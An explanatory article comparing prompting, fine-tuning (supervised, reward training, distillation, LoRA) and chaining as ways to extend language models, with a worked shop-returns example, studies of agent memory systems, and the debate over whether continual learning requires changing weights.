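# Context, fine-tuning and chaining: three ways to extend a language model after pretraining

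## What changes when a model is prompted, trained further or run in a loop

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Developers train it on a very large body of writing (pretraining), adjust it in further rounds of training and release it. After release, the numbers inside the network normally stay fixed, even during a conversation, and they hold no information about events after the training data ends. People can change how the released model behaves in three ways. They can change its context, which is the text it reads before it answers. They can fine-tune it, which means training it further on new data and so changing the numbers inside it. Or they can use chaining, which means feeding the model's output back to it as input over many steps.

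Most products combine all three methods. A coding assistant, for example, runs on fine-tuned weights, reads a project's files as context, and works in a loop, editing code and running tests. Researchers disagree about how much each method could achieve alone, and their disagreement is hard to follow without knowing what each method changes.

### From weights to text

The numbers inside the network are its weights. GPT-3, which OpenAI described in 2020, had 175 billion of them. The network handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. In one forward pass, it runs the tokens so far through a fixed stack of layers (96 in GPT-3) and computes, for every token in the vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. A small program then uses those probabilities to pick a token, adds it to the end of the text and runs the network again, so an answer of 300 tokens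 takes 300 forward passes.

Picking the token is called sampling, and a setting called temperature controls how much chance is involved. At zero, the program always takes the most probable token. At one, it draws each token with the probability the network gave it, so the same question can get a right answer on one try and a wrong answer on the next. Reward training, described below, depends on this variation.

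A model's context is all the text it receives as input, and the context window is the maximum length of that text. GPT-3's window held 2,048 tokens, enough for about ten to a hundred worked examples. Current models take hundreds of thousands of tokens or more. Information that is in neither the context nor the weights has no effect on the answer. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a graduate textbook (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), describes the model as a function from a prompt to an answer, $f(p) \rightarrow a$, with no memory between calls. A chatbot seems to remember the previous question only because the program around it pastes the earlier conversation into each new prompt.

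Pretraining sets the weights. The training program shows the network real text, compares its prediction for each next token with the token that actually follows, and shifts the weights a little so that the true token becomes more probable. The quantity that training pushes down is the loss, and for pretraining it is

$$-\sum_i \log p_\theta(u_i \mid u_{i-k}, \dots, u_{i-1})$$

where the $u$'s are the tokens of the text, $k$ is the number of earlier tokens in view and $\theta$ stands for the weights.

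### The three routes in one notation

Write $c$ for the context and $y$ for the output, with tokens $y_1, y_2$ and so on. A model is then a probability distribution over outputs:

$$p_\theta(y \mid c) = \prod_t p_\theta(y_t \mid c, y_{<t})$$

Here $y_{<t}$ is the output written so far. Apart from the randomness of sampling, $c$ and $\theta$ are the only parts of the formula that anyone can change.

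Changing the context means replacing $c$ with another text $c'$ while leaving $\theta$ unchanged. The new text may include an instruction, a document fetched by a search program, notes from an earlier session or a few solved examples. When the model's behaviour follows such examples or information, this is called in-context learning. The effect lasts only as long as the text stays in the context window.

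Fine-tuning replaces $\theta$ with $\theta + \Delta\theta$. The change is present in every later call, including calls with contexts that nobody anticipated during training.

Chaining keeps $\theta$ fixed and lets the model's own output build up the context:

$$y_k \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid c_k), \qquad c_{k+1} = c_k + y_k + o_k$$

The plus sign means joining texts end to end, and $o_k$ is anything that came back from outside at step $k$, such as a search result or an error message. A chain of thought has no $o_k$ because the model writes the intermediate steps and the answer itself, in one context. In a tool loop, an ordinary program around the model (the scaffold, or what van Duijn and colleagues call the harness) runs the commands the model writes and pastes the results into the context. In a recursive call, the model gives a subproblem to a fresh copy of itself, which has its own context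 and returns only the answer.

Chaining is not sharply defined, since a model generates even a plain answer one token at a time, with each token fed back in. The term is useful when the final answer depends on intermediate text. Such text can matter a great deal, because a single forward pass can do only a fixed amount of computation.

### What one training update does

Every kind of fine-tuning repeats the same cycle. The program computes a loss on some text, works out for each weight which direction would lower that loss, and moves the weight a small step that way. The methods differ in where the text comes from and how they grade it.

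Supervised fine-tuning uses pairs of an input $x$ and a target text $y$ that somebody has chosen. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, give the standard objective, which as a loss is

$$-\sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Supervised fine-tuning uses the same loss as pretraining, but counts only the target tokens. A target token to which the model already gave a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and one to which it gave 0.01 adds 4.6, so the tokens the model did not expect contribute most to the update. The weakness is that the model trains only on text it did not write. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, a research post by an AI company that offers a training service, points out that a model trained this way can make an early mistake that its examples never contained, and then drift further and further from what it was trained on.

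Reward training has no target text. The model produces its own attempts, and a check decides which to reinforce. The best-known public recipe comes from DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*. For each question the model writes 16 answers. A program compares the final result with the known solution or, for code, runs the tests, and gives each answer a reward $r_i$. The score that drives the update is the advantage:

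$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right, with a reward of 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The loss, in simplified form, is

$$-\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i \, \frac{p_\theta(y_i \mid x)}{p_{\text{old}}(y_i \mid x)}$$

where $G$ is the 16 attempts and $p_{\text{old}}$ is the model that wrote them. Lowering it makes the right answers more probable and the wrong ones less so. The full version limits how far one update can move the model and adds a penalty for straying from a reference copy. If all 16 answers are right, or all are wrong, every numerator is zero and the question teaches nothing. With this method the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the version trained by reward alone, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 problems of AIME, an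 American school mathematics competition.

However, a checked answer provides little information beyond whether the attempt was right or wrong, while a supervised example carries information in every token. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* estimates that DeepSeek-R1-Zero's whole training run supplied about 5.3 million bits, at one bit per attempt, for a model with hundreds of billions of weights.

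Distillation trains a model, the student, to match the output probabilities of a teacher. In the on-policy form the student writes the text and the teacher grades every token of it. The loss is

$$\sum_t \left[ \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log p_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \right]$$

averaged over texts that the student samples. A token is costly when the student thought it likely and the teacher did not. Thinking Machines Lab shows a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan, where the right answer is zero because they melt. The student model treated it as plain arithmetic. The heavy penalties fell on the tokens that opened its wrong turns, and the wrong final answer got almost none, since it followed predictably from what came before.

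On-policy distillation can take much less compute than reward training. In figures from the Qwen team, which Thinking Machines Lab reproduces, reward training took a small model to 67.6% on AIME in 17,920 hours of processor time, while on-policy distillation from a similar start reached 74.4% in 1,800. The comparison somewhat overstates the savings because it leaves out the compute needed to produce a teacher that can already do the task. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) lists Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5 among the models whose training includes the method. The teacher may also be the student itself with extra text in its context, which is one way to move behaviour from the prompt into the weights.

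LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a choice about which numbers to train, and it works with any of these losses. A network's weights sit in large matrices. Hu and colleagues freeze each chosen matrix $W_0$ and add to it the product of two thin ones:

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

In GPT-3, $W_0$ can have 12,288 rows and 12,288 columns, which makes 151 million numbers. If $B$ has four columns and $A$ has four rows, together they hold about 98,000. $B$ starts at zero, so training begins with the model unchanged. For GPT-3, the file stored for each customised version shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes, and one copy of the large model could serve a hundred versions by swapping these small files in and out.

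How much LoRA gives up compared with full fine-tuning depends on the amount of data. Thinking Machines Lab found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium supervised datasets but fell behind when the data exceeded the capacity of the added matrices. In reward training, it matched full fine-tuning even with the smallest possible matrices, as one would expect if the reward signal carries so little information. LoRA also worked better when applied to all the layers, whereas Hu and colleagues had adapted only the attention matrices. Models trained by the two methods can still differ when their scores are equal. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, found that the two methods produce weight matrices with very different structures.

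### A returns rule and twelve orders

An invented case shows how the three methods apply to one problem. A shop that used to accept returns for 30 days now gives 45 days for full-price goods and 10 days for sale goods. A customer service assistant, built on a model whose training data predates the new rule, has to decide whether twelve orders can still be returned. Seven were at full price and arrived 3, 17, 26, 33, 38, 44 and 52 days ago. Five were sale goods and arrived 8, 12, 21, 29 and 60 days ago.

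Without the rule, the model falls back on what is common in its training data, say 30 days. It then accepts three of the full-price orders and four of the sale orders, whereas the new rule allows six and one, respectively. Six of the twelve verdicts are wrong, but the total accepted is seven either way, so a shop that tested its assistant only by asking how many orders qualify would miss these errors.

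Stating the rule in the prompt supplies the missing fact, so $c$ contains both limits and the model only has to compare numbers. The shop can change the rule by editing the prompt.

Working order by order splits the task into easier steps. If the assistant must give the total straight away, the network has to make twelve comparisons and count the results before it writes the first digit. If it first writes a line for each order, with the type of goods, the days since delivery, the limit and the verdict, each step is easy and it can count the verdicts it has written. But this helps only when the rule is already in the context or the weights. Without the rule, the model will apply the 30-day limit to all twelve orders, however carefully it works through them. A loop with a tool could improve the answer by looking up the rule on the shop's website, but the rule would still reach the model as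 text in the context.

The shop could also train the model to follow the rule. For supervised fine-tuning, it would collect perhaps a thousand past orders with correct verdicts but never state the rule, so the model would have to infer the limits from the cases. The cases may not determine a limit exactly. If the slowest accepted return of a sale order took 9 days and the fastest refused one took 12, limits of 9, 10 and 11 days all fit the data equally well. The shop can avoid this by adding cases just on either side of the limit, or by also training on the text of the rule.

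Reward training would be harder to get started. Suppose the program gives a reward only when all twelve verdicts are right. A model that guessed each verdict at random would succeed once in 4,096 attempts, so with 16 attempts per question, about one batch in 256 would contain a success to reinforce. A model that consistently used 30 days would do worse, because nearly all its attempts would be wrong in the same way. Asking about one order at a time would solve much of the problem.

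Thinking Machines Lab wanted an assistant that knew the company's internal documents. A pretrained model of any size can only guess what they say, because it has never seen them. The company therefore used supervised fine-tuning to teach the model the documents, then on-policy distillation to shape how the assistant behaves. On-policy distillation grades the model's own attempts, so it does little to teach information that never appears in them.

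### Who controls each route, and what it costs

The user controls the part of the context that they type or upload. The application builder writes the rest, including the system prompt (standing instructions that most users never see) and the rules for fetching documents. The builder also writes the scaffold, which sets how long a chain may run and which tools it can use, though a user can start a modest chain by asking the model to work step by step. Only someone who holds the weights can change them, meaning the company that made the model if it is closed, or anyone with enough hardware if the weights are downloadable. Some companies also let customers train a closed or hosted model through a paid service. LoRA makes this practical because each customer's version is a small file on a shared server.

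Training a model on a rule takes more computation at the start than putting the rule in a prompt, but it avoids processing the rule again on every call. Suppose the shop's full returns policy, with its exceptions for gifts and faulty goods, takes 400 tokens. Over a million calls, the model processes 400 million tokens of policy. Training on a thousand examples of 200 tokens each, three times over, processes 600,000 tokens. Since a training step needs roughly three times the computation of reading the same text, this is equivalent to reading about 1.8 million tokens. Over the million calls, prompting therefore takes more than 200 times as much computation as training. The two are equal after 4,500 calls, which a shop with 200 calls a day reaches in about three weeks.

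The calculation leaves out the work of collecting and checking the thousand examples, and of testing that the trained model can still do everything else it did before. The shop must repeat this work whenever the rule changes, so a rule that changes every two weeks would never be in use long enough to make up for the training. The calculation also leaves out a saving for prompting. A server can store its processed form of a passage that opens every prompt, so the repeated 400 tokens take much less computation than new ones. For a short rule, prompting will usually be more convenient, whatever the token count. The balance shifts toward training when the material runs to thousands of pages.

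Chaining also adds tokens to every call. At 30 tokens per order, working through twelve orders takes 360 tokens, or 360 million over a million calls. The model processes prompt tokens in parallel but generates only one token per forward pass, so generated tokens take longer and providers charge more for them.

Meta's *Methods for adapting large language models* (2024) advised small teams against pretraining, noting that one of Meta's own models had taken 1.7 million hours of processor time to train. It recommended fine-tuning, document retrieval or examples in the prompt instead. It called the last of these the cheapest, but warned that every added token raises the cost of each answer.

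### Where the methods came from

Before 2018, developers commonly designed a separate network for each language task, even when part of it was pretrained. Fine-tuning a whole pretrained model replaced that practice. *Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification* (2018) used one network design for six classification tasks and outperformed systems built specifically for them. It already included techniques to limit catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier knowledge during new training. Within two years, fine-tuning was the standard method. Its main drawback was that each new task needed thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples.

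*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the GPT-3 paper, tried to do without fine-tuning. The researchers put an instruction and at most a few dozen examples in the prompt and left the model's weights unchanged. On TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with an instruction alone, 68.0% with one example and 71.2% with the most examples they used, which beat fine-tuned models tested under the same conditions. On many other tasks, it did much worse than fine-tuned models. The paper left open whether GPT-3 was learning a task from the examples or recognising one it had met in pretraining, and people still argue about it.

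GPT-3 was poor at adding numbers of more than three digits. In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) suggested that this was partly because the model had to produce the answer in one forward pass. They trained models to write out the intermediate steps first, in a "scratchpad". To add 29 and 57, the model writes that 9 plus 7 gives 6 and carries 1, then that 2 plus 5 plus 1 gives 8, and then writes the answer, 86. After training on sums of up to eight digits, the larger models with a scratchpad could also solve some nine- and ten-digit sums, while models without one failed completely.

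Another of their experiments is an early example that covers all three routes. A model with 137 billion weights had to predict the output of short computer programs, either directly or after writing out each step of the program's run. It learned the task from three examples in the prompt or from fine-tuning.

| | Examples in the prompt | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 11% | 20% |
| Steps written out first | 26.5% | 41.5% |

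Each method improved results further when combined with the others. The prompted model's 26.5% depended on lenient marking, because the model kept giving the final value the wrong variable name and would have scored about zero under strict marking. Writing out the steps did not always help. On programs written by people, with only 374 training tasks, the model that wrote out its steps got 5% right, while the one that answered directly got 10%.

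In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) got a similar effect without training. They put eight worked solutions in the prompt, and the accuracy of the largest models on school word problems more than doubled. The gain vanished when the model wrote a row of dots instead of the reasoning, or gave the reasoning after the answer. At the time, only models with about 100 billion weights benefited, and smaller ones wrote fluent reasoning that made no sense. That limit no longer holds, since the model in the Qwen team's comparison of training compute has 8 billion weights.

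In between, developers began to train the chains themselves. DeepSeek-R1-Zero was instructed only to reason first and then answer, and its reward depended on the answer and the format. It was given no worked solutions, either in its prompt or as training targets. Over 10,400 training steps, its written reasoning grew steadily longer, and it began to check its work and go back over mistakes.

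## The view that context and stored notes are enough

New employees usually get better at a job over the first few months as they learn where the files are, which customers need careful handling and what the boss dislikes. A model with frozen weights does not improve this way. Some people in the field think this matters less than it seems, because a model can read most of what an employee has to learn.

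Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, expressed this view in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Patel employs video editors who spend months learning his tastes and his audience's, and he asked when a model could do the same. Amodei thought existing methods might be enough, or nearly enough. Pretraining and reward training give a model much broader knowledge than any one person has, and in-context learning supplies what is particular to the job. He called in-context learning a somewhat weaker and shorter-lived version of human learning on the job, but said a million tokens "can be days of human learning." In his example, an engineer may need six months to understand a codebase that a model reads into its context before starting work.

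Patel objected that programming is unusual because a codebase already records in writing much of what a programmer needs to know. He doubted that many other jobs have such a record. He added that context windows had barely grown for about two years, and that people find models get worse at using very long ones. Amodei replied that longer contexts need no new discovery, calling this "an engineering and inference problem." For every token in the window, the server has to store intermediate results that are used to process later tokens (the KV cache), and these fill the chips' memory. Models may also do badly at long lengths because developers trained them at shorter ones. Steven Byrnes disputes this in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, for reasons that belong to the case for changing the weights.

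Amodei was not certain that context would be enough. He said Anthropic was also working on models that learn on the job and had a good chance of succeeding within a year or two, but that trillions of dollars of revenue could be earned without such models.

### How much work fits in a context window

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, has estimated how much work experience a context window could hold. A video of the worker's screen, at two frames a second and 250 tokens a frame, uses 500 tokens a second. If text is enough, a day's record takes about 30,000 tokens for reading and about 60,000 for six hours of thinking at the speed of speech, which Epoch AI rounds up to a total of 100,000. The text column below applies this daily total to each window.

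| Context window | Screen recording | Text only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million tokens | 33 minutes | 10 days |
| 10 million tokens | 5.6 hours | 100 days |
| 10 billion tokens | 7.6 months | about 270 years |

The 7.6 months are round the clock. In eight-hour days they come to nearly 700 working days, or almost three years.

Amodei's figure of "days" for a million tokens matches the text column. An eight-hour day of screen recording takes 14.4 million tokens, 144 times as many as a day of text, so his case is much stronger for a job done by email than for video editing. Even the text figure overstates what a company has on file, because most of those tokens represent the worker's unspoken thoughts. Epoch AI itself points out that companies would need new systems to capture their staff's work and share it with models.

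It also warns that models can lose track of what they are doing well before the window is full. In a test where models run a simulated vending machine business, some suddenly start losing large sums. Google DeepMind held back a 10-million-token version of Gemini 1.5 Pro because of its cost. Epoch AI put the growth of context windows at 30 times a year, which is hard to reconcile with the standstill Patel described. At that rate, windows would grow from 1 million to 10 billion tokens in under three years.

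### Notes that pass from one model to the next

Hunter Jay argues in *Prosaic Continual Learning* (February 2026) that a model need not keep the whole record if it can write down what mattered. After each task, the model writes a few short memories and some longer documentation. The scaffold puts the memories into every later context, while the documentation stays on disk until the model opens it. Coding assistants already work roughly like this. Jay thinks the results have been mediocre because good notes are hard to write, since the model has to work out what it learned from the task and predict how a fresh copy of itself will respond to the note.

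Jay proposes to train this skill by reward. One copy of the model does a task and writes notes, other copies attempt further tasks with those notes, and the reward depends on how they all do:

$$R = f(r_1, \dots, r_n) - g(\ell_1, \dots, \ell_n, L)$$

Here $r_i$ is the score of copy $i$, $\ell_i$ is the length of its memories and $L$ is the size of the context window. As a first guess, Jay would make 89% of the later tasks similar to the first, 10% unrelated and 1% identical. The unrelated tasks are meant to teach the model when to ignore its notes.

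The notes will eventually fill the window. Jay imagines a model that has a million-token window and needs half of it for the current task. Ten tasks a day, each adding 1,000 tokens of new memories, would fill the other half in 50 days. By then the developer may have released a better model, which would inherit the notes and compress them. Jay concedes that the notes supply information but that the model becomes more intelligent only with the next release.

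Jay had not tested the training scheme, but Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a similar one in *Auto-Dreamer*. They froze the model that does the tasks and the one that takes notes after each session, then trained a third to rewrite batches of notes into a shorter set. They rewarded it for the frozen agent's success with the new set, and for how far that success fell when they hid some of the notes at random. The model gained nothing by keeping duplicates, because hiding one does no harm. They trained it only on ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science tasks, where the agent then succeeded 41.1% of the time, 7 points above the best rival method and with a twelfth of the notes. It also led on household and web-browsing tasks without further training. In *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026), reward training taught small models to use ordinary files as memory, though only within a single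 task. Both results support Jay's view that developers can train models to keep useful notes, so even the case for notes relies on some fine-tuning before release.

Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) announced a commercial version called "dreaming", a scheduled process that looks for patterns in an agent's past sessions and tidies its memories. According to The Decoder's *Claude's new "Dreaming" feature is designed to let AI agents learn*, the process can read up to 100 sessions and writes a new memory store, leaving the old one intact.

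Keeping the old store is sensible, because notes can badly hurt an agent's performance. Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Memory from Unstable Growth*, found that the same procedure could write a helpful playbook on one run and, on another, a playbook that left the agent up to 69.6 points worse off than having none. Across three models and three benchmarks, average success was 54.1% without a playbook, 55.5% with one, and 53.8% when the agents chose which lessons to keep. The researchers then tested each block of notes by including it at random in practice tasks and comparing success with and without it. They kept the blocks that helped, grew several playbooks and used whichever version did best on fresh practice tasks, or no playbook at all. Success rose to 66.9%. The models had written useful lessons, but it took testing on practice tasks to identify them. A company would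 have trouble copying this without a supply of practice tasks that it can score.

### How an episode becomes a rule

Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, describe a memory system for frozen models in unusual detail. They work for The Memory Company, which sells such systems. To see how theirs works, suppose the assistant at the shop from the earlier example accepts the return of a sale item 12 days after delivery. A supervisor later supplies the correct sequence of actions, which is to look up the limit for sale goods (10 days) and refuse the return.

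A program lists the differences between what the assistant did and what it should have done. The same model then rereads the conversation alongside this list and writes one rule, such as "WHEN a customer wants to return sale goods more than 10 days after delivery, THEN refuse the refund." It adds a title and a question that a later assistant might ask, such as "Can this customer return a sale item?" If the rule leaves out a decisive detail from the correction, the program rejects it and sends the model a description of what is missing. The memory server screens out harmful or worthless entries and merges duplicates.

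When another customer brings back a sale item, the assistant searches the memory. The server matches the query against the stored questions and ranks the results by relevance and by how earlier assistants rated them. The rule then enters the context as text. The assistant must follow it or explain why it does not apply, and afterwards it rates the rule. The assistant cannot add to the memory during a conversation, so a confident mistake cannot enter it before the outcome is known.

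Often the only feedback is whether the outcome was right. After a success, the model records the action it identifies as decisive. After a failure, it may record only what to avoid, because the feedback does not include the right answer.

### Ninety-seven banking tasks, four times each

Tablan and colleagues tested the system on the banking part of τ-bench, a public test for customer service agents. The agent must search about 700 policy documents for the bank's rules, while another model plays the customer. The agent passes a task only if the bank's database ends in the right state. The agents went through all 97 tasks four times, starting with an empty memory. In a second experiment, each model read the finished notes that the other had written from corrections.

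| Average success | No notes | Notes from verdicts | Notes from corrections | The other model's notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 6.4% | 10.3% | 17.0% | 28.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.8% | not run | 39.7% | 31.4% |

The averages for a model's own notes include the first round, when the model had little to read. With corrections, Mistral Large solved 9 tasks in the first round and 23 in the fourth, and Claude Sonnet 5 went from 26 to 48. Neither model improved without notes.

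These are large gains, but the agents were repeating tasks for which they had already received the answer. Tablan and colleagues reply that the memory holds more than cached answers, because the simulated customer behaves differently each time and one model's notes helped the other. But both models faced the same 97 tasks, so this does not show that the notes help with new ones. The first round suggests that they did not. By the end of it, the agents could draw on rules from most of the other tasks, yet they did about as well as agents without notes. The researchers attribute this to the benchmark, where each task depends on its own rule. Each condition was also run only once, with feedback that was never wrong.

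Having the right rule in the memory did not guarantee success either. In the fourth round, Mistral Large still failed about three quarters of the tasks. After solving a task, it solved it again the next time in 65% of cases, only slightly more than the 61% it managed without notes. Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 83% of cases with notes and 70% without. The comparison covers only two models, but it fits Jay's argument that stronger models make better use of notes.

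### Why a company might prefer notes

A note takes effect as soon as the agent saves it. Changing the weights requires training equipment and, as Tablan and colleagues point out, new evaluation and safety checks each time. Notes also work with closed models, whose weights customers can't see, and private information can stay out of training.

Staff can read a note and delete it if it is wrong. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* contrasts this with a harmful pattern in the weights, which nobody knows how to remove reliably.

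Notes can also remain useful after the model that wrote them is replaced. Jay points out that a company with its own fine-tuned model may have to train again whenever a better one comes out, whereas it can give the new model a folder of notes the same day. In the banking test, Mistral Large did better with Claude Sonnet 5's notes than with its own. But notes do not always transfer well between models. Tablan and colleagues cite earlier work in which one model did worse with another model's memory than with no memory at all.

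### Limited space, and skills that are hard to write down

Notes take up room that the model needs for its task. Farhat, Desmond and Kyrillidis (2026), in *Decoupling Memory from Context*, work out how fast the burden grows. If each of $N$ tasks adds a note of up to $B$ tokens to a shared file that starts at $L_0$ tokens, and the model reads the whole file every time, the total it reads is at most

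$$N L_0 + B\,\frac{N(N+1)}{2}$$

If the file starts empty, the model adds one 100-token note per task, and it reads the whole file each time, it reads about 50 million tokens over a thousand tasks. If it instead reads at most $K$ notes per task, it reads at most $NKB$ tokens in total, where $N$ is the number of tasks and $B$ is the number of tokens per note. With a limit of twelve notes, the total for the same thousand tasks is at most 1.2 million tokens.

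Their system, GraphMemory, links notes that may be useful together. The model reads a short index and picks up to six notes. A program then follows links from those notes, trying the most often helpful links first, and stops at twelve notes or 2,500 tokens. The researchers used two sets of financial questions to compare GraphMemory with ACE, a system whose model reads its entire playbook every time.

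| Test and model | Accuracy without notes | With GraphMemory | With ACE | Tokens to build GraphMemory's notes | Tokens to build ACE's notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70% | 81% | 85% | 20 million | 131 million |
| Formula, Qwen3.8-27B | 67–69% | 84% | 83% | 8 million | 42 million |
| FiNER, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75% | 75% | 78% | 57 million | 327 million |
| FiNER, Qwen3.8-27B | 72% | 77% | ran out of memory | 31 million | – |

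With Claude Haiku 4.5, GraphMemory was less accurate than ACE on both tests, and on FiNER its notes did not improve the model's accuracy. It was much cheaper to build, but the extra search nearly doubled the time per question. The index still grows with every note, but more slowly. Farhat and colleagues call the results preliminary, but the results do show that a memory can grow without filling the context.

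A reader of Jay's essay made the objection more broadly, arguing that people who rely on notes have less attention left for other things, and that experts stand out because they no longer need to look things up. Jay replied that people may depend on long-term memory only because they can hold about ten things in mind at once, and that a model that can hold a million might not need it. The reader was not persuaded, because they had found current models' attention to be worse than a person's in many ways.

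Another reader argued that a model can learn the rules of chess from its context, but that nothing suggests it could learn to play like the best humans by reading games there. Jay answered that a model could play a newly invented game, write down its mistakes and start the next session with those notes, improving each time. The reader agreed that models can learn rules this way but doubted that they could reach mastery, because much of a strong player's skill is lost when put into words.

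Epoch AI considers the same difficulty and suggests that models could use idle time to rework their notes, or store experience as a trained KV cache instead of text. A trained cache might hold more of a skill than a written summary can. But someone would have to train it, staff could not read it, and it would not work in a different model, so a company that chose it would lose most of the advantages of notes.

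## The view that the weights must change

Practice changes a chess player's brain, so the player can have a skill without being able to put it into words. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who also studies how brains learn, thinks AI needs an equivalent of this change. In the March 2026 essay that disputes Amodei's view, he argues that some kinds of learning require changes to the weights, however much text a model can read.

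His central claim is only that a model trained to imitate a learner and then frozen cannot have acquired the learner's ability to keep learning. He warns readers not to conclude that language models are stupid or that they could never scale to superintelligence.

### New knowledge and a sealed datacenter

Byrnes distinguishes information from knowledge, by which he means a new way of thinking about the world. A shop assistant who reads that the returns limit is now 45 days gains information, while a student who comes to understand calculus gains knowledge. Byrnes thinks people who recommend longer contexts and better notes are trying to stop models from losing information, when the harder problem is to build new knowledge.

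One of Byrnes's examples of real learning is AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for board games. It started with random weights, had no expert games to copy, and became an expert by playing against itself and adjusting its weights. Byrnes doubts that any set of notes could let a 15-year-old skip the 20 years it takes to become a world expert in some field. He also says that no context could turn GPT-2 into GPT-5.

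He then imagines a datacenter full of geniuses, sealed off for the equivalent of 100 years with a virtual world to live in. When it opened, it would contain new sciences and new schools of philosophy. Frozen language models could do the same only if they could build on sciences that were absent from their training and existed only as text in their contexts. Byrnes therefore asks whether a model given a giant textbook of a completely unfamiliar science could understand the field, criticise it and extend it. He answers "absolutely not". If he is right, the sealed models would get stuck at their first truly new field.

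### Why a frozen model could not copy a learner

In his argument about imitation, Byrnes imagines training a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to predict each move another AI makes as it learns the Atari game Breakout by trial and error. Over a million rounds of training, that AI goes from random play to skilled play. The transformer's weights are then frozen. Byrnes thinks it would not keep improving over the next ten million moves until it played far better than anything it had seen, even with all those moves in its context.

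Byrnes accepts that imitation could work in principle. An ideal imitator that could consider every possible computer program would discover the other AI's learning algorithm and run it. But training a transformer can only find the frozen network that imitates the other AI most closely. That network would have to reproduce, in the temporary numbers it computes while running, what happens when another network changes its weights millions of times. According to Byrnes, the only practical way to find out where millions of updates lead is to carry them out, which means running the learning algorithm itself. He accepts that a model can imitate a few updates in context, and that it can imitate a person before and after a month of studying category theory, but he doesn't accept that it can imitate the month of study.

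A footnote adds that 10,000 forward passes of chain of thought would make no difference. Byrnes defends this in the comments with another thought experiment, in which developers remove all linear algebra from a model's training data and then put textbooks on the subject in its context. He argues that nobody can understand eigenvectors without first understanding matrices and how to multiply them. Within one forward pass, each layer can build only on the layers before it, so the number of layers limits how many new ideas the model can build on one another. After writing a token, the model starts again from the first layer with the same weights, so if the textbook made no sense to it before, its own notes won't either. A human student changes while reading, so a page that was baffling in the first week is clear by the fifth.

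The essay limits its argument to imitation, but current models have also had reward training. In the comments, Byrnes says he believes the argument also applies to reward training, because that too produces a frozen model that would have to imitate millions of updates.

### Objections and answers

The longest exchange was about chain of thought. One reader pointed out that each written token carries a result from the last layer back to the first layer of the next pass, so a long chain allows many more sequential steps than a single pass. The reader suggested that a model could write itself an explanation of matrices, in the terms it can use most easily, and build on it in later passes. The reader thought current models were bad at this but that reward training might teach it. Byrnes answered that the textbook presumably explains matrices well already, and that the model's notes are just extra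 pages of textbook.

The reader is right about the number of steps. A network with 96 layers that writes 10,000 tokens can carry out up to 960,000 layer computations in sequence. However, results from late layers can reach early ones only through the tokens the model writes, and a token from a vocabulary of 150,000 carries at most about 17 bits. Byrnes also concedes that a model could in theory emulate any computer by writing in its context, though without understanding what that computer was doing. His claim that chaining changes nothing is therefore a prediction about what trained models will be able to do in practice, which experiments could disprove.

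Another reader raised the conjecture that in-context learning approximates Bayesian inference, in which a learner weighs hypotheses by how well they fit the evidence, and asked why it should then be weaker than training. This challenges the claim that a frozen model has too narrow a range of hypotheses to choose from. Byrnes replied that Bayesian inference can only pick among hypotheses the learner already has, and that a new science would be far outside them. Whether it would be depends on how new the science is. For example, a matrix is a table of numbers with rules for combining it with other tables, so a model that knows arithmetic may already have most of the parts.

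A reader who builds agents challenged the distinction between knowledge and information, asking why a system that stores new facts in a database and looks them up when needed should not count as learning. Byrnes answered with the example of Grog, a man from 30,000 BC who can look up anything in a thousand textbooks and has to invent a cheaper lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. Grog would need years of study before he could start. The reader objected that textbooks explain how ideas connect, and that models, unlike Grog, already understand a great deal. Byrnes replied that anyone alive today who woke up in 2100 would be as helpless as Grog with the sciences invented in between. The analogy is persuasive about people, but the two disagree about whether a model with the whole textbook in its context has the same difficulty.

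Some readers offered counterexamples to the claim about imitation. One cited a paper in which a transformer trained on another AI's learning history seemed to improve much faster than that AI had. Byrnes suspected that the transformer had copied good strategies the other AI found later in its training, and the reader agreed that this was possible given the graph. Another reader built a small network that imitated an algorithm for choosing among slot machines. It was trained on runs of 50 steps and kept learning up to step 100. But that algorithm only needs to store how often it has tried each machine and what the machine paid. A network can easily track this without changing its weights, while Byrnes is talking about learners that have far more to remember.

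The suggestion that matters most for developers was to let a model learn something in context, have it write training data about what it learned, and then fine-tune it on that data. This is consistent with Byrnes's premises but avoids his conclusion, because it changes the weights. He agrees that such a system would be a real continual learning algorithm, whether or not it worked well, and he expects somebody to invent a good one eventually. But he doubts that a closed group of language models could come up with useful new concepts and train them into their own weights.

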